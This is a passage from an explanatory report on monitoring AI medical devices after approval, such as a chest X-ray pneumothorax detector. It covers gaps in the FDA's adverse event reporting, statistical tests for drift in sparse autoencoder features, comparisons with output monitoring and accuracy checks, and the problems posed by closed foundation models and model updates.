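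A low number of reports doesn't show that a device is safe. The database doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, and the companies with the most reports may be the most diligent about reporting. All 943 reports also lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. In both reports classified as deaths, the family did not attribute the death to the device. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury after a heart test gave a false negative, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake.

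Babic and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the system collects reports of individual events, while many AI failures are visible only across a group. A device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a healthy patient may be working correctly, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if it estimates 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, and no single patient's report would show this. Doctors may also ignore a useless product without reporting it.

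One proposal is for manufacturers to send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data and conditions of use. Feature counts could help with this, since a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's scanners or patients have changed.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Of 903 AI devices, 43 had been recalled by August 2024, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no adverse event report in the FDA's database and no safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. They matched devices by name, so they may have missed some reports. Many of the recalls may also have had little to do with AI, since 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

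### A monthly procedure

A manufacturer could monitor the features of its pneumothorax detector in five steps:

1. Record a baseline at each hospital, meaning the share of X-rays that activate each feature and how strongly.
2. Count again each month and test whether each share has changed.
3. Investigate large changes by looking at the X-rays and asking the hospital about new scanners, wards or treatments.
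4. Have radiologists label a sample of X-rays with and without the feature, and measure the detector's accuracy in each group.
5. If accuracy has fallen, warn users, restrict or retrain the detector, and report an incident where the law requires it.

The hospital could count the features itself and send only monthly totals, which would reduce the privacy risk. But the manufacturer would need the hospital's help to get the X-rays and diagnoses for the later steps.

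Suppose the drain feature was active on 4% of X-rays in the baseline and on 7% of the 1,000 X-rays taken this month. If p₀ is the baseline share, p the new share and n the number of X-rays, the usual test is

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n) = 0.03 / √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 4.8

A z this far from zero would occur by chance only about once in a million tests, so for a single feature it is very strong evidence of a change.

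However, the manufacturer would be testing thousands of features: the autoencoder for MAIRA-2, the report-writing model, has 16,384. If the manufacturer investigated every feature with p < 0.001, it should expect about 16 false alarms a month even if nothing had changed. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% a month, it can divide 0.05 by 16,384, which gives a z threshold of about 4.7. The drain feature barely exceeds it. Even then, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year could be as high as 46%.

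### Why the test is less reliable than it looks

The calculation assumes that the manufacturer knows the baseline exactly. If the 4% is an estimate from 10,000 earlier X-rays, the uncertainty in that estimate reduces z to about 4.5, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

Repeated X-rays are a bigger problem. Hospitals often take several X-rays of a patient with a drain, so 1,000 X-rays may come from far fewer people. If each patient had three X-rays and a drain was in place for all three or for none, z would fall to about 2.8. The manufacturer should count patients instead of images.

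The formula also fails for rare features. If a feature is normally active on one X-ray in 1,000, six such X-rays in a month are enough to pass the threshold. The chance of six or more is about 0.0006, hundreds of times higher than the manufacturer intended. With several thousand such features, the manufacturer would get a few false alarms every month. An exact test based on the binomial distribution avoids this problem.

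A strict threshold also makes real changes easier to miss. Even if the true share rose to 7% and all 1,000 X-rays came from different patients, the count would exceed the threshold in only about 55% of months. A test on 4,000 X-rays would almost never miss this change, but a small hospital may need several months to take that many.

Monitoring fewer features would help more. If the manufacturer chose 20 groups of features in advance, such as one containing all the features that respond to drains, the threshold would fall to about 3.0 and the chance of detecting the rise in a month would be about 92%. It could use the groups it had already validated against radiologists' labels. However, it would be less likely to notice a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

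### Alarms without harm

A real change in a feature may be harmless. The share of X-rays with drains could rise because the hospital opened a chest surgery ward. The detector might even find a larger share of the collapsed lungs present, because it is better at detecting them in patients with drains.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated the difference between change and harm very clearly. They used two networks that compute 1,024 numbers for each chest X-ray and pass them to a linear head. If w is the head's list of weights for one diagnosis, any change δ in the activation for which

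w · δ = 0

leaves that diagnosis's score as it was. The researchers constructed changes for which this was true of every output. A monitor that watched the activations raised an alarm for all six of these changes, although none affected the predictions. A monitor that watched the scores raised none.

They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by adding blur or reducing the contrast. The activation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score monitor in 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in the activations, measured by squared length, had no effect on the five diagnoses they studied, so a manufacturer that investigated every internal change would waste a lot of time.

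The researchers' activation monitor did not use sparse features, which might do better because a manufacturer can calculate how much each one affects the score. With a linear head, the change in the average logit is

change in average logit = Σ (change in average fᵢ) × (w·dᵢ) + change in average w·ε

A feature whose weight w·dᵢ is near zero can be ignored for this purpose, however much its rate changes. In the example above, the drain feature is active on an extra 3% of X-rays. With a strength of 2.0 and a weight of 1.1, it adds 2.2 to the logit for each of those X-rays but raises the average logit by only 0.03 × 2.2 ≈ 0.07. A monitor that tracked only the average score might miss this change, but the feature's activations can be used to find the patients to check.

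This still shows only that the score changed. The manufacturer needs diagnoses to find out whether it became less accurate.

### Harm without an alarm

Feature monitoring can also miss a serious failure. For example, a hospital might start treating small collapsed lungs without a drain while expanding heart surgery, after which many patients have chest drains.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays in a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
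| Collapsed lungs | 40 | 40 |
| Collapsed lungs with a drain | 32 | 12 |
| Drains in other patients | 8 | 28 |
| Share of X-rays with a drain | 4% | 4% |
| Collapsed lungs found | 35 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | about 70% |

The detector misses more than twice as many collapsed lungs as before, yet the drain feature is active just as often. The number of alerts might not fall either, because false alarms in the heart surgery patients could replace the missing true alerts. The manufacturer could detect this change by counting how often the drain and pleural line features are active together. But 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, so the manufacturer would have to know which pairs to watch.

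Badea and colleagues observed a similar failure in a further experiment with two other networks, in which they shifted the activations so that the scores changed. The four larger shifts worsened the Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the true answers. The score monitor detected all four of these shifts, but the activation monitor detected none.

The study's evidence has limits. "Harm" here means a worse score on an accuracy measure, not an injured patient. The changes were artificial, and the two main networks fell short of the researchers' own minimum for accuracy. The two additional networks, however, were more accurate and confirmed the main finding.

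Other harms would not affect the activations. Growing automation bias, for example, could leave more patients untreated while the features and scores stay the same. This gap could be important because problems with how people used a device were the most common type among the recalled products Ren and colleagues studied.

### Comparison with existing methods

The most direct way to monitor a device is to compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. In the example above, about 35 confirmed cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall in sensitivity from 88% to 70%. If 4% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, finding 35 cases would mean checking nearly 900 X-rays. Radiologists read these X-rays anyway, so their reports could provide most of the labels within days. For this detector, feature monitoring may therefore reveal the problem little or no sooner than a good accuracy check.

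Reports can miss the detector's errors, because a radiologist who trusts the detector may overlook the same cases. Someone should therefore review a sample without seeing the detector's answers. For some products, labels take much longer to arrive. If a model predicts cancer within five years, the manufacturer can't wait for outcomes before looking for drift, so an early signal would be much more valuable.

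A model's average performance can stay steady even when the data it receives changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) examined a model that looked for 14 findings in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images from a Canadian hospital group taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The model's average AUC stayed about the same through the first wave of the pandemic. A drift test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change, though with a delay.

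The new patients may not have made the model less accurate at the 14 findings, so the drift test did not necessarily find a failure that the accuracy check had missed. Kore and colleagues recommend using drift tests alongside accuracy checks, for example to decide when to pay for new labels. They also found that accuracy for individual findings was more sensitive to change than the average, so a manufacturer should track accuracy for pneumothorax separately.

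The drift tests needed a lot of data. With 500 X-rays, the combined test never detected an increase in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it needed an increase of 40%. Sensitivity also varied for reasons the researchers could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. Feature monitoring would probably miss similar changes.

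The simplest alternative to features is to monitor the model's outputs. In Kore and colleagues' experiments, a test that used only the outputs was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. Badea and colleagues found that the change in average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score would worsen, while their activation monitors did no better than a simple average of earlier results. But one activation monitor was the best guide to losses in AUC. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that output tests were much better for some changes and activation tests for others, and that the activation tests depended heavily on which network produced the activations.

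Drift sometimes comes with lower accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The researchers tested it on X-rays from a different equipment manufacturer, age group or hospital department. Its AUC fell each time, and their drift test was most sensitive to the change of manufacturer.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* takes another approach, applying industrial quality control methods to medical images. In simulations with 100 images a day for two months, the method detected a change from adult to child X-rays and a change of data source. A hospital might well notice changes this large without software, and the results don't show how well the method would detect a gradual change.

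### A test with sparse features

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested sparse features directly, but on everyday photos. They trained autoencoders on several layers of two image classifiers and recorded the average feature strengths for each type of object. They then compared each new photo's feature strengths with the averages for the object the classifier had predicted. A poor match suggested the photo was unlike the training data.

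The table shows the AUC for distinguishing familiar photos from images with unfamiliar content, averaged over eight collections.

| Classifier | Sparse features | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 0.924 | 0.894 |
| ResNet-50 (an older design) | 0.896 | 0.893 |

The improvement was clear for ViT but negligible for ResNet-50. At a setting that accepted 95% of familiar photos, the features wrongly accepted 30.5% of unfamiliar images for ResNet-50, slightly worse than the best alternative's 29.3%.

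One of the eight collections consisted of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, and the method identified them as unfamiliar, with an AUC of about 0.98 for both classifiers. The classifiers had been trained on photos of animals and objects, so this result is no evidence that the method would work in a hospital, where it would need to distinguish one kind of chest X-ray from another.

Karmacharya and colleagues had a language model name the features and judge whether the active ones matched each image. The names matched familiar photos more often than unfamiliar ones. This may be the more useful result, because a manufacturer could use such names to decide whether to call the hospital about a new scanner or a new kind of patient. But the researchers did not test whether the names helped people find the cause of a problem faster.

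Their method also checks one image at a time. It could warn a radiologist that an X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, which monthly counts can't do. But it might miss a change in the mix of patients if each X-ray still resembles the training data.

The evidence so far supports using output monitoring and regular accuracy checks as the main methods, and sparse features to investigate what those methods find. To justify a larger role for features, a manufacturer would need to run the model on several years of a hospital's past X-rays and show that the features gave earlier or more accurate warnings than the outputs did.

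### Models that manufacturers cannot open

A manufacturer needs access to a model's activations to monitor its features. It can get this access easily if it trained the model or built on one with downloadable weights. A hospital that wants to check the device independently usually has no such access, but it can still monitor inputs, outputs and diagnoses.

Manufacturers have the same problem if they build on another company's closed model. They send it questions over the internet and get answers back, but never see its activations. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that the company that develops an application usually did not develop the foundation model, a general model that others adapt to many tasks.

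Few medical devices may be affected so far. Mesko found no authorised device that runs on a large language model. However, Innolitics describes UpDoc, a device cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for decisions. If more such devices reach the market, the lack of access will matter more.

The FDA's discussion paper raises monitoring of both the foundation model and the manufacturer's own model, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the paper also lists limited visibility into other companies' foundation models as a risk. But a model can be monitored without reading its activations. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical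 Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates, for example through contracts and technical controls.

The FDA also suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, and that device manufacturers could cite this information with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, it would include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. The list does not include access to activations, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything.

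A developer could run an autoencoder itself and send the manufacturer only the feature strengths. This would protect the model's weights, but the manufacturer would have to trust the developer's features and the names given to them. The manufacturer could also pass the same inputs through a separate open model and monitor that model's features. It might notice that the patient population had changed, but it would learn nothing about how the developer's closed model used those inputs.

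Innolitics proposes a simpler check: run the same test cases every night and compare the answers. If the answers change more than usual, the developer has probably changed the model. This check needs no access to the activations and tests the model's answers, which matter most to the manufacturer, so it would probably be a better first defence than feature monitoring even for an open model.

### When the model is updated

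Retraining the detector would interrupt the monitoring record, because the old features may not carry over to the new version. The share of X-rays that activate the drain feature could fall from 4% to 1% right after retraining, with no change in the patient population.

After a model update, the manufacturer would need to extract and name the features again and establish a new baseline. It can avoid waiting months for that baseline by running the new version on stored X-rays from each hospital. It could also run both versions side by side for a month. If the old version's features stayed steady while the new version's differed, the patients probably had not changed.

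The manufacturer could connect the old and new records by looking for features that respond to the same stored X-rays in both versions. Groups of features would probably be easier to match than single ones, since even two autoencoders trained on the same model can divide the same information differently. If the drain features had no match, the manufacturer would have to start that record again.

This fits poorly with change control plans, which are meant to let manufacturers update their models more often. A company that retrained its detector every three months would have only three monthly counts for each version and would have to keep validating new features. Accuracy tests are much easier to reuse. The manufacturer can give each new version the same labelled X-rays and compare its sensitivity on images with and without drains, even if the features have changed.
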